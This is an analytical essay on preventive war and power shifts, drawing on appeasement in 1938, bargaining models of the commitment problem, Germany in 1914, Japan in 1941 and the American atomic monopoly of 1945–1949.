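Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, which opened a new stretch of Czechoslovakia's border to attack. The Chiefs of Staff, who headed Britain's army, navy and air force, then reported that Czechoslovakia was impossible to defend. Britain and its allies might liberate the country at the end of a long war, but German bombers would devastate British cities in the meantime. When the Cabinet discussed this report on 22 March, Chamberlain, by now prime minister, and Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, argued against threatening Germany. They wanted to press Czechoslovakia to make concessions over the Sudetenland, its mainly German-speaking border region.

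One minister, unnamed in the minutes, agreed that Britain was short of aircraft and guns but asked, "Would the relative position be any better tomorrow?" He expected that within a couple of years Germany would use the resources of central and eastern Europe to overcome its weakness in a long war. Other ministers replied that in two years the RAF would have up-to-date aircraft and the anti-aircraft defences would have modern weapons. This did not answer his question, because Germany would also have two more years.

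On 16 September, with war apparently close, Inskip asked the Chiefs of Staff what Germany would gain by absorbing Czechoslovakia without a fight. They had not finished their study two weeks later, when Chamberlain agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland. Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, considered how delay would affect both sides in a note of 20 September. He accepted that Germany might keep or extend its lead in bombers. But he expected British air defences to improve so much within six to twelve months that Germany would lose its only chance of a quick victory, and he concluded that it would be better to fight later.

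### Did Britain give way in order to buy time?

Ripsman and Levy (2008) argue in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* that Britain made concessions to Hitler mainly to gain time, disputing appeasement's reputation for naivety. They define appeasement as a series of one-sided concessions meant to avoid war at least in the short term. A government may make them to settle grievances, to free itself for a greater threat, or to gain time to rearm or find allies. In their account, British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. These leaders believed that the balance of power had already shifted in Germany's favour by 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland, and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

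The political scientist Christopher Layne agrees that Chamberlain wanted time but disagrees about its purpose. Layne argues that Chamberlain hoped to make Britain strong enough to deter Germany, so that Hitler would negotiate instead of going to war. Either aim would have led to similar decisions in 1938, and a cautious government could pursue both. Pischedda does not choose between the two accounts, but points out that Chamberlain spoke of the need for military strength in private letters to his sisters as well as in public. This makes it less likely that he talked about rearmament only to answer his critics.

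In the interview *Did Appeasement Allow the British Breathing Space to Rearm?*, the historian Tim Bouverie (2019) argues that it did not. He says that Chamberlain believed he had brought back peace at Munich and so refused to speed up rearmament afterwards, although Halifax and other ministers urged him to. If so, Chamberlain cannot have regarded the agreement only as a way to prepare for war. The refusal was not complete, though, because the Cabinet approved larger orders for fighters in November 1938. Bouverie also says that people at the time did not defend appeasement as a way to gain time. That is hard to reconcile with the Cabinet's discussion in March, when ministers defended their policy by describing the weapons Britain would have two years later.

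Pischedda's main objection is that a policy meant to gain time can still fail if the rival uses the time better. By one index that combines military, industrial and population strength, Germany's share of the great powers' total rose from 14 per cent in 1934 to 24 per cent in 1939, while Britain's rose from 9.5 to 13 per cent. Even with France included, the allies' share fell slightly, from 19 per cent, well above Germany's in 1934, to 18.5 per cent, well below Germany's in 1939.

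The change on land was probably more damaging than the one in the air. In 1938 France had five divisions on Germany's western border for every German one, but a year later it had only two and a half. Germany also went from three tank-based panzer divisions to six, while Britain and France had nothing similar. Germany's western fortifications were at an early stage in 1938 and almost complete when war began.

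By waiting, Britain also lost Czechoslovakia as a potential ally. The country had mountainous terrain, strong fortifications and a large arms industry, and its army would have inflicted heavier losses on Germany than Poland's did in 1939. Instead, Germany took the Sudetenland without a fight and occupied Prague in March 1939, gaining huge stocks of weapons, working arms factories and raw materials. A war in 1938 would probably have destroyed the weapons and might have damaged the factories.

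The historian Williamson Murray, on whom Pischedda relies for many of these details, concludes that a war in 1938 would have ended in Germany's defeat with much smaller losses. Nobody can test this conclusion, which depends partly on what France would have done. Pischedda considers a French offensive unlikely. Britain would also have gone to war with only five squadrons of modern fighters.

But British fighters mattered less in 1938 than ministers supposed. German fighters had too short a range to escort bombers to Britain from German bases, and bombers without an escort were extremely vulnerable. To keep up a bombing campaign against Britain, Germany first had to conquer France or Belgium, and it was much less able to do so in 1938 than in 1940. Britain needed its new fighters and radar in 1940 because France had fallen. The extra year helped Britain prepare to defend itself alone, but it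 also made France's defeat more likely because the German army grew during that time.

Pischedda attributes the British mistake to *competition neglect*, the tendency to focus on one's own abilities and pay too little attention to those of competitors. He gives the example of film studios that all release expensive films on the same holiday weekend because each considers only the quality of its own film. Governments imagining a war can hardly ignore an enemy's present strength, but Pischedda argues that instead of asking how both sides will grow, they ask the easier question of whether they can fix their own weaknesses. He adds that the error is hard to correct because fighting before those weaknesses are fixed feels imprudent.

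Alternatively, ministers may have compared both sides' growth but relied on wrong forecasts. That may fit the years before the autumn of 1936, when the forecasts were too optimistic. It fits 1938 poorly, because by then intelligence reports indicated that Germany was growing faster in the air and on land, and Pischedda found no sign that ministers disbelieved them. But much of his case rests on what ministers did not discuss, and minutes are not complete records. Ismay's note also suggests a more sensible reason for waiting. If only air defence could save Britain from a quick defeat, Britain could gain from delay without ever matching Germany overall. That reasoning was too narrow, because whether bombers could reach Britain in strength depended on the armies in France.

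### The same race as Hitler saw it

On 5 November 1937 Hitler told his foreign minister and military chiefs that Germany needed more territory in Europe and could obtain it only by force. He set 1943 to 1945 as the latest period for action and said Germany's position could only get worse after that. This account comes from *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (Hossbach, 1937), which his military adjutant wrote five days after the meeting.

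Some of Hitler's reasons concerned conditions within Germany. Its equipment was modern but would become obsolete, it could not keep its "special weapons" secret forever, and it was running short of men for new reserves. The Nazi movement and its leaders were ageing. Hitler also feared a food crisis that Germany would lack the foreign currency to relieve. His other reasons concerned rival countries, which would have rearmed by 1943 to 1945, reducing Germany's relative strength. They would also expect an attack and strengthen their defences every year. He noted that Czechoslovakia's fortifications and the Austrian army were improving.

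This preventive motive led Hitler to look for earlier opportunities. He wanted to attack Czechoslovakia at once if civil strife paralysed the French army or if France became involved in another war. He thought a war between Italy and the two western powers was possible as early as the summer of 1938. He also expected the conquest of Austria and Czechoslovakia to add to Germany's lead by providing shorter borders, about twelve new divisions, and, if Germany expelled three million inhabitants, food for five to six million people. The unnamed British minister warned of a similar gain four months later.

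The generals doubted that Germany was strong enough to use its advantage, though they did not challenge the forecast that it would fade. Werner von Blomberg, the war minister, and Werner von Fritsch, the head of the army, insisted that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies. Fritsch calculated that France would still have superior forces on Germany's western border even while fighting Italy. Blomberg warned that Germany's own western fortifications were of little value and that the Czech ones were formidable. Hitler replied that Britain would stay out and that France would not fight without it, and within three months both generals had lost their posts.

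Wright and Stafford explain in *A Blueprint for World War?* that the service chiefs had asked for the meeting because a steel shortage was putting rearmament far behind its targets, and they wanted Hitler to decide who should get the steel. Germany had therefore reached limits of its own while Britain was struggling to catch up. Although the document has long been seen as a master plan for the war, events did not follow it. Hitler took Austria in March 1938 even though France was neither in civil war nor fighting Italy. He wanted a war because of his racial ideology and his wish for territory, and Germany's fading lead affected when he was willing to start it.

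Hitler applied the same reasoning in 1938, when his generals opposed attacking Czechoslovakia because the army was not ready. According to Murray, whom Pischedda quotes, Hitler answered that by the time the German army was fully prepared, its opponents would be too, and that what mattered was whether Germany was superior now. Unlike the British Cabinet in March, he compared how both sides would change. He was still not a good judge of risk, since he wrongly expected Britain to stay out.

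### What waiting needs in order to work

In 1859 Britain had the stronger industry and was behind only in one new type of ship, whereas in 1938 it was behind in the air and on land, and its rival was growing faster. A plan to wait out a rival's lead therefore needs a forecast of the rival's growth, which *Warrior*'s builders had little need to make. It also needs a date by which the follower's total strength, not just its yearly output, will have improved relative to the leader's. Britain's air defences were far better placed in 1940 than in 1938, but the year after Munich was too short for Britain and France to improve their overall position.

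The follower must also avoid gaining time through concessions that strengthen the leader. Britain conceded nothing to France while it was building *Warrior*. The concessions of 1938 gave Germany Czechoslovakia's arms industry and removed the Czechoslovak army from Germany's flank, so Britain had to gain more from the delay just to keep its relative position.

The leading country's aims matter as much as the follower's industrial capacity. Napoleon III, the French emperor, hoped to use his ironclad fleet to secure British support, and he had little to gain by attacking a much larger navy with a single new ship. Hitler wanted to conquer territory and believed that delay would make it harder. His opponents' rearmament could deter him only if they became strong enough before he decided to act. Until then, it showed him that his advantage was running out. A slow programme therefore left a long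 period in which an aggressive leader could see the danger coming and still had the strength to strike first. Under the British proposal of October 1937, the RAF would have reached Germany's 1938 strength in the summer of 1941, but Germany invaded Poland in September 1939. Britain would not necessarily have been safer without rearming, since Hitler's other reasons for haste would have remained.

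## When the leader expects to be caught

A leading country may have a reason to attack before a follower catches up even if, unlike Hitler's Germany, it has no wish for conquest. When the follower is confident of catching up, the leader has to consider what it will demand once it is strong. The follower may sincerely promise to demand nothing, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. If its government tells the public to be patient because the country will overtake its rival within five years, the rival also learns how long it has left to act.

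Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys things both sides value, there is normally a peaceful division of whatever they are disputing that both would prefer to fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they failed to agree on one. One of Fearon's answers is the commitment problem. No court or police force can enforce agreements between governments, and a side that is growing stronger will later have a reason to break them.

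### A promise the follower cannot keep

Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1, such as the revenue of a border province, in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period would get the whole prize in both periods, and the war would cost each side 0.2 once. The leader would win a war in the first period with probability 0.9, but in the second period with probability only 0.3, because the follower is rearming.

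1. Fighting now gives the leader 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 on average.
2. If the leader keeps the peace, the most the follower can give it in the first period is the whole prize, 1.
3. In the second period the follower could expect 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 from fighting. It will accept no less, so the leader can get at most 0.5.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.5 to the leader, and it attacks.

Both sides would be better off with a different bargain. If the leader took 0.9 in each period and the follower took 0.1, the leader would get 1.8 in total instead of 1.6, and the follower would get 0.2 instead of the 0 it can expect from war now. But in the second period the follower could get 0.5 by fighting instead of the agreed 0.1, so it would break the agreement, and the leader knows this in advance.

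The figure of 1.5 also assumes that the leader gets the best possible terms in the second period. If the follower sets the terms instead, the leader gets only what it could expect from fighting then, which is 0.1, and peace is worth 1.1.

Small changes to the numbers make peace possible.

| Case | Leader's chance now | Leader's chance later | Cost of war to each side | Fighting now | Best possible peace |
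|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Smaller shift | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Costlier war | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Weaker leader, same shift | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general rule that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives what it could get by fighting. In the original example, the follower's expected payoff from war rises from 0 to 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 the two sides together save by avoiding war. The speed of the shift also matters, because a follower that gains the same strength gradually has more chances to compensate the leader.

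In Powell's version of the problem with no final period, war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the leader attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough, because the chance of winning would have to fall by more than 100 percentage points.

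Fearon's own model is much more prone to war, because its cost is a single payment and the winner then keeps the prize for ever. The leader attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the follower's chances of winning now and later, c is the leader's cost, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, c = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.10, an increase in the follower's chance to only 0.12 makes attack worthwhile. Few real victories last for ever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this kind do not explain how peace returns after the fighting starts, and Germany's recovery after 1918 is an obvious case of a defeat that settled nothing for long. A leader that expects the follower to rise again within twenty years has less to gain from beating it now.

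Fearon stresses that the leader in these models fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the follower is stronger, even if it has no fear of invasion. He gives the example of the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the Gulf's oil could have used American dependence on oil to extract concessions. The problem can arise even when both sides agree exactly on who is stronger and by how much, so better intelligence or warmer diplomacy would not remove it.

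### Shifts that the leader can only suspect

In the example, the follower grows automatically. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts in power result from a decision to invest in weapons, which the follower can choose not to make. If the leader can see any such investment, the threat of preventive war deters the follower from starting, and peace holds. If the leader cannot see it, the follower may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength when it is too late to stop. Because the leader knows this, it may strike without conclusive evidence.

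In the same example, the leader might attack on little evidence. Suppose it cannot tell whether the follower is arming, and that the leader's chance of victory will stay at 0.9 if the follower is not. Suppose also that the leader takes the whole prize in the first period and the follower dictates terms in the second. Peace is then worth 1.7 to the leader if the follower is not arming and 1.1 if it is. Fighting now is worth 1.6, so the leader attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is more than one in six, which means it could attack even if it believed the follower was probably innocent. If the leader could instead count on the best terms in the second period, it would attack only if it thought the chance was above 80 per cent.

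Secrecy helps a follower in a patent race, but when the rivals are states that could go to war, it also takes away the follower's best way to prove that it has nothing to hide.

### Germany and the Russian army of 1917

After losing a war to Japan in 1905, Russia rebuilt its army. In 1914 it adopted the Great Programme, which was to add more artillery and nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by about 1917. At the time, Russia had about 1.4 million men under arms in peacetime and Germany had about 800,000. The programme would have raised the ratio of Russian to German soldiers from about 1.75 to 1 to nearly 2.4 to 1 if Germany's army had stayed the same size. Both countries also had allies, and Russia's main ally, France, had an army about as large as Germany's.

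German planners worried at least as much about railways. They intended to defeat France in about six weeks, while Russia was still assembling its troops, and then turn east. French loans were paying for new lines towards Russia's western border, which would give Germany less time. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled a conversation in the spring of 1914 with Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff. In Jagow's account, Moltke said that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany could cope after that, so he wanted a war soon, while Germany still had a reasonable chance.

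Fearon uses this case to show why a bargain was hard to reach. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it could support Slav nationalism in the Balkans more boldly, and Austrian and German leaders thought this might break up Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally. To avoid a preventive attack, Russia had reason to promise restraint in the Balkans. But Austria could not have enforced that promise against the stronger Russia of 1917, and Fearon considers such a deal too obviously worthless to propose.

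He does not claim that the expected shift alone caused the war. At the start of the July 1914 crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of Russia's growth made them much more willing to risk war if Russia refused.

Historians disagree about how much Germany wanted that war. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that its leaders sought war to make Germany a world power. Others argue that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took a calculated risk, hoping to split Russia from France through a diplomatic victory and accepting that the attempt might end in war. Christopher Clark, in his history of the crisis, spreads the responsibility among several governments. If Fischer is right, the Russian programme mainly affected when Germany fought, but if Bethmann Hollweg was taking a calculated risk, the programme explains much of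 why that risk seemed acceptable.

Europeans also underestimated the cost of fighting. Van Evera (1984) describes how they came to believe that attackers had the advantage and that wars would be short, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders. The German chancellor expected a "brief storm". In the worked example, a leader that mistook a cost of 0.3 for one of 0.2 would start a war that it would have avoided with a correct estimate. Expecting a short war was not foolish in general. Powell cites a count of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about fifteen months on average, but 13 of them lasted three years or more.

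### Japan between the American fleet and the oil embargo

Japan had a much weaker claim to be the leader in 1941. The United States had a far larger economy and a larger navy, but it had divided its ships between two oceans, and for the moment Japan was stronger in the western Pacific. Japanese naval planners had long believed Japan needed about 70 per cent of American naval strength to have a chance in a war close to home. In July 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the US Navy by about 70 per cent. The planners calculated that Japan's strength relative to the American navy would fall from a little over 70 per cent in late 1941 to 65 per cent in 1942, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944.

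Japan faced a second deadline after its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States froze Japan's assets, and oil shipments stopped. Japan had been buying about four-fifths of its oil from America. Osami Nagano, the head of the naval staff, told the emperor that the reserves would last two years, or a year and a half if there was a war. American officials had used economic pressure to discourage further expansion, but the embargo also meant that Japan would grow weaker every month it waited, even before the new American ships arrived.

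In November Japan offered to withdraw from southern Indochina in return for oil, and the United States answered by asking Japan to leave all of Indochina and China. Neither could easily trust the other to keep a bargain, because Japan might use the oil to prepare its next advance, and the United States could cut off supplies again in 1943, when its fleet would be twice as strong as Japan's.

The closing window only partly explains Japan's decision to attack. Its prospects in 1941 were poor, and its leading admiral, Isoroku Yamamoto, had warned that he could promise success only for the first six months to a year. The last row of the table shows how a weak starting position reduces the value of fighting now, even when the coming decline is just as steep. Japanese leaders chose war partly because they found the peaceful alternative, giving up their conquests in China, almost intolerable.

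Historians differ on how reasonable that choice was. The political scientist Scott Sagan interprets it as a calculated gamble by leaders who saw only bad options. Eri Hotta puts more weight on how Japan was governed, noting that several leaders privately doubted Japan could win but would not take responsibility for saying so. Historians also disagree about the embargo. Some think President Roosevelt meant to allow limited oil sales and that officials below him turned the freeze into a complete ban, while others think he intended the ban. If the first view is right, Roosevelt did not fully intend the measure that most shortened the time Japan had to act.

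### How often states act on a closing window

Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of opportunity* (1984) examines whether states go to war to exploit a temporary advantage. Germany and Japan did, but in other important cases states did not. Germany had a far better opportunity in 1905 than in 1914, because Russia had just lost a war and was in revolution. Germany's dispute with France over Morocco could have served as an occasion for war, but Germany agreed to a conference instead. In the following years Admiral John Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the Royal Navy destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too large, and Britain never tried it. Some Americans called for a preventive war while only the United States had atomic bombs, but their government did not start one.

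Germany's restraint in 1905 fits the commitment problem to some extent. A leader that expects to keep its advantage can wait, however large the advantage is, so its incentive to attack depends on how much it is about to lose. But German leaders could have foreseen that Russia would recover, so this is at best part of the explanation.

Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, a list of wars cannot show how often a shift in power leads to war, because it leaves out the shifts that passed peacefully. The doctoral dissertation *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict* notes that states rise and fall all the time and that large shifts often occur without war. It adds that two states may also be cooperating, which gives them more to lose.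 By comparison, the 78 wars in Powell's count, which had many different causes, amount to only about one every two years worldwide.

The difference may arise partly because leaders rarely know how power will shift. Most models assume that both sides foresee the shift exactly. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than the standard models predict. This is consistent with Debs and Monteiro, since doubt about whether a rival has a secret programme can provoke an attack even if doubt about whether a visible trend will continue gives a leader a reason to wait.

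Statistics on the subject are also hard to interpret because the leader may prevent the shift it expects. If its threats deter the follower from arming, the data will show neither a shift nor a war. If it attacks in time and wins, the data will show a war but no shift. A weak correlation between measured shifts and wars is therefore consistent with either a strong or a weak effect of expected shifts on war.

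### Sprinting, bargaining and accepting parity

A leader that expects to lose its advantage can also try to renew it. When Britain feared in 1909 that Germany was catching up in dreadnoughts, the large battleships that had made earlier ones obsolete, it ordered eight in a single year. Three years later Germany was giving priority to its army, and Britain was still ahead when war came. Building up arms this way is cheaper than war but may have to continue indefinitely. Powell describes a separate route to war that starts from this burden, in which a state decides that the expected cost of one war to remove the threat is lower than the cost of arming against a rival permanently.

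Bargaining can work if it changes the follower's future strength, rather than relying only on promises about how the follower will use that strength. Fearon points out that a rising state may benefit from giving away or limiting the sources of its new power, because doing so makes it less likely to be attacked. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was often expected to let its rivals gain some too.

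Concessions by the weaker side are riskier when they involve places or resources that produce military power. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Powell, building on later work by Fearon, shows that even this kind of bargaining can stay peaceful if each concession shifts power only slightly. It breaks down when a concession shifts power abruptly, as when a state loses a mountain pass. The fortified Czechoslovak border, which Germany gained in 1938, was a concession of this kind.

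The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 combined bargaining with an acceptance of parity. The United States could have built the world's largest fleet, but it agreed to scrap big warships still under construction. Britain, which had long insisted on a navy as large as the next two combined, accepted equality with the American fleet in battleships. British leaders did not expect to fight the United States, so they had less to fear from a stronger America's demands. The limits were easy to check because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Japan accepted 60 per cent of the American total, which angered many of its naval officers. It announced in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

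## The American atomic monopoly and the hydrogen bomb, seen from both sides

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Most American officials expected the Soviet Union to build one eventually, so they had to choose between attacking while they were ahead, bargaining, enlarging their arsenal and accepting that the monopoly would end. They disagreed about how long it would last. Stalin was spending heavily to end it as soon as possible.

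### Three years or twenty

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, expected the American monopoly to be short. In the autumn of 1944 they told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Bush suspected that President Roosevelt wanted Britain and America to keep the bomb to themselves after the war. Bush thought this would drive the Soviet Union to an extraordinary effort to build its own. He and Conant therefore proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body that would have access to every atomic laboratory and plant in the world.

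General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. He expected the bomb to give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, wanted to continue research and production as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviet government more manageable.

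In *(W)Archives*, Houghton (2014) traces Groves's figure to his talks with American industrialists. One DuPont official told him that the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford, which made plutonium for the project. On 1 June 1945, senior executives gave more moderate estimates to the Interim Committee, a group of officials advising on atomic policy.

| Company | Way of making bomb material | Time the Soviet Union would need |
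|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | electromagnetic separation of uranium | at least 3 years, with captured German scientists |
| DuPont | plutonium from reactors | at least 4 or 5 years, with the basic plans |
| Union Carbide | gaseous diffusion of uranium | at least 10 years, without American knowledge |

A country needs only one of these methods to build a bomb, so the slowest one is a poor guide to when the country will succeed. The Soviet Union chose plutonium and took four years. The Interim Committee concluded that America was three to ten years ahead in production plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But Groves became more confident of his own figure. In June 1948 he told magazine readers that the Soviet Union would have needed at least ten years even if it had received complete American blueprints in 1945.

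American intelligence analysts were closer, but their estimates got worse. In October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) recounts that by July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this forecast five days before the first Soviet test. According to the National Security Archive, they gave the 1953 date again in September, three days before President Truman announced that the test had taken place.

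These analysts believed that a shortage of rich uranium ore would hold back the Soviet programme. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium. But the analysts trusted pre-war geological surveys more than the calcium figures and concluded that the Soviet Union lacked the ore for such a programme. They also based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and knew that a bomb could work.

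### The case for holding back

The scientists who argued for restraint also expected America's lead to be short. In June 1945, a month before the first test, seven of them at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They estimated that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. They did not think secrecy or control of uranium mines could delay this for long. Nor did they think a larger stock of bombs would make America safe, because an enemy that feared being outnumbered might be tempted to strike first.

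Franck and colleagues opposed using the bomb on Japan without warning. If an international agreement was possible, they argued, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it required, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Even if an agreement was impossible, they thought the United States should delay the start of the race to increase its head start. It needed another five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, and other countries would join the race only reluctantly while they had to guess whether the bomb worked.

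On this view, restraint could lengthen the lead. Soviet behaviour gives the argument some support. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes a Soviet project that was small until August 1945 and became a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. But Soviet spies had already reported on the Manhattan Project, so restraint would not have kept Stalin guessing for as long as the Chicago scientists hoped.

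After the war, Stimson argued for an agreement in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) of 11 September. He thought the Soviet Union might take anywhere from four to twenty years to get the bomb, and argued that the date mattered much less than whether it would be a willing partner when it had one. He wanted the United States to approach Moscow directly and offer to stop improving and making bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The United States might also impound its existing bombs if all three countries agreed not to use any without the others' consent.

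Stimson admitted that this approach might let the Soviet Union produce bombs a little sooner. But he thought it more dangerous to negotiate with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", because that would deepen Soviet distrust and encourage a secret race. Two months earlier, he had advised Truman to explore how to use the head start to obtain political reform in the Soviet Union. He now believed that such demands would cause resentment and make reform less likely.

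Truman's Cabinet showed little enthusiasm for Stimson's offer, and the discussion turned to whether America should give away its secrets. In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the members of Congress questioned opposed sharing them. Byrnes, meanwhile, tried to use the bomb as leverage at a conference of foreign ministers in London. According to the Department of Energy history, his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes came home with little to show. Holloway explains that Stalin deliberately became more stubborn because he feared that any compromise would look like weakness and invite more pressure. This is good evidence that the monopoly gave America little diplomatic leverage, but it does not prove that Stimson's offer would have worked.

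### Why the talks on international control failed

In November 1945 Truman and the leaders of Britain and Canada proposed a United Nations commission to work out controls on atomic energy in successive stages. The American plan came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, a public administrator. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 listed the stockpiles, plants and skilled people that made up the monopoly, and considered how America would stand some years later without an international agreement.

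The Acheson–Lilienthal Report expressed doubt that inspectors could police a world of national atomic programmes. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Inspectors would not need to prove that a mine or reactor had a military purpose, because any country operating one on its own would already be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. America would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages.

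Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan in June 1946, added that no great power should be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, and then work out controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The commission endorsed the American approach in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and later talks achieved nothing.

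The order of the steps mattered because stopping halfway could leave either side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union might open its mines and laboratories and give up its programme while America still had its bombs and the knowledge to make more. Admiral Turner pointed out, in a discussion recorded in State Department files, that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its stock. Under Gromyko's plan, America would destroy its bombs while the Soviet Union might continue in secret. A paper prepared for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, printed in the State Department record, identified no realistic inspection system that would prevent such secret work. The two plans shared a form of the commitment problem, because neither government could bind itself to complete the process.

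Some Americans partly blamed their own side for the failure. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) printed the views of a committee that still considered the Acheson-Lilienthal ideas sound but criticised the American delegation for insisting on its proposals "on a take-it-or-leave-it basis". More flexibility might have kept the talks alive, but it probably would not have produced an agreement, because Stalin's government was extremely secretive and was already ten months into a crash programme when Baruch spoke.

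### How the Soviet Union shortened the lead

Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give America an advantage in the post-war settlement. On 20 August 1945 he signed a decree that put Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, in charge of a special committee on the atomic bomb. Nothing suggests that he expected the American monopoly to end without an exceptional Soviet effort.

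Espionage made the Soviet effort faster and less likely to fail. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the American bomb, passed its plutonium design to Soviet agents. Soviet physicists had ideas for a lighter and more powerful bomb, but the project's leaders copied the American one first because they knew it worked. They did not test their own design until 1951. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet industry still had to find the uranium, build reactors and extract the plutonium, which took most of the four years.

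The programme put great demands on a country that had just lost more than twenty million people in the war. Prisoners built many of its plants. Early in 1949, corrosion in the main plutonium reactor in the Urals forced a shutdown. To save time and scarce uranium, the staff removed thousands of radioactive fuel slugs for reuse, and many workers received very high doses of radiation. From that year the plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied villages downstream with drinking water. The villagers did not know about the danger and had no influence on the pace of the work.

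The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came twenty months after the government's own target date. It ended the American monopoly but left the United States far ahead in numbers. According to Holloway, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November, or for a third until 28 December. The United States had about 170 bombs in mid-1949.

American analysts underestimated the growth of the Soviet stockpile too. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* put the maximum Soviet stock in 1955 at 20 bombs if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. Later estimates give about 200 Soviet weapons in 1955, though by then America had about 2,400. The Chicago scientists had been right to distinguish between building a first bomb and catching up with America. Their estimate of three or four years for a first bomb was nearly correct,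 but catching up took far longer than the eight to ten years they expected.

### Why the United States did not attack first

A preventive attack would have been hardest to carry out early in the American monopoly. The United States had 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. In 1948 only about thirty bombers could carry them, and a team needed about two days to assemble each bomb.

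Military planners did not believe that even a much larger attack would defeat the Soviet Union. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949) examined an atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities and concluded that it would do enormous damage but would not by itself make the country surrender. Holloway describes the war plan that followed in December, in which Soviet armies would overrun much of western Europe despite the bombing, and the Western allies would have to return from Britain and North Africa, roughly as they had in 1942 to 1945. Attacking first would therefore have meant starting another world war and probably losing western Europe at the outset.

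American estimates that put the Soviet bomb too late may also have helped keep the peace. Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 had no reason to regard 1948 as their last chance to attack safely. The motive for preventive war grew stronger only after the Soviet test, when an attack risked atomic retaliation, at least against America's allies.

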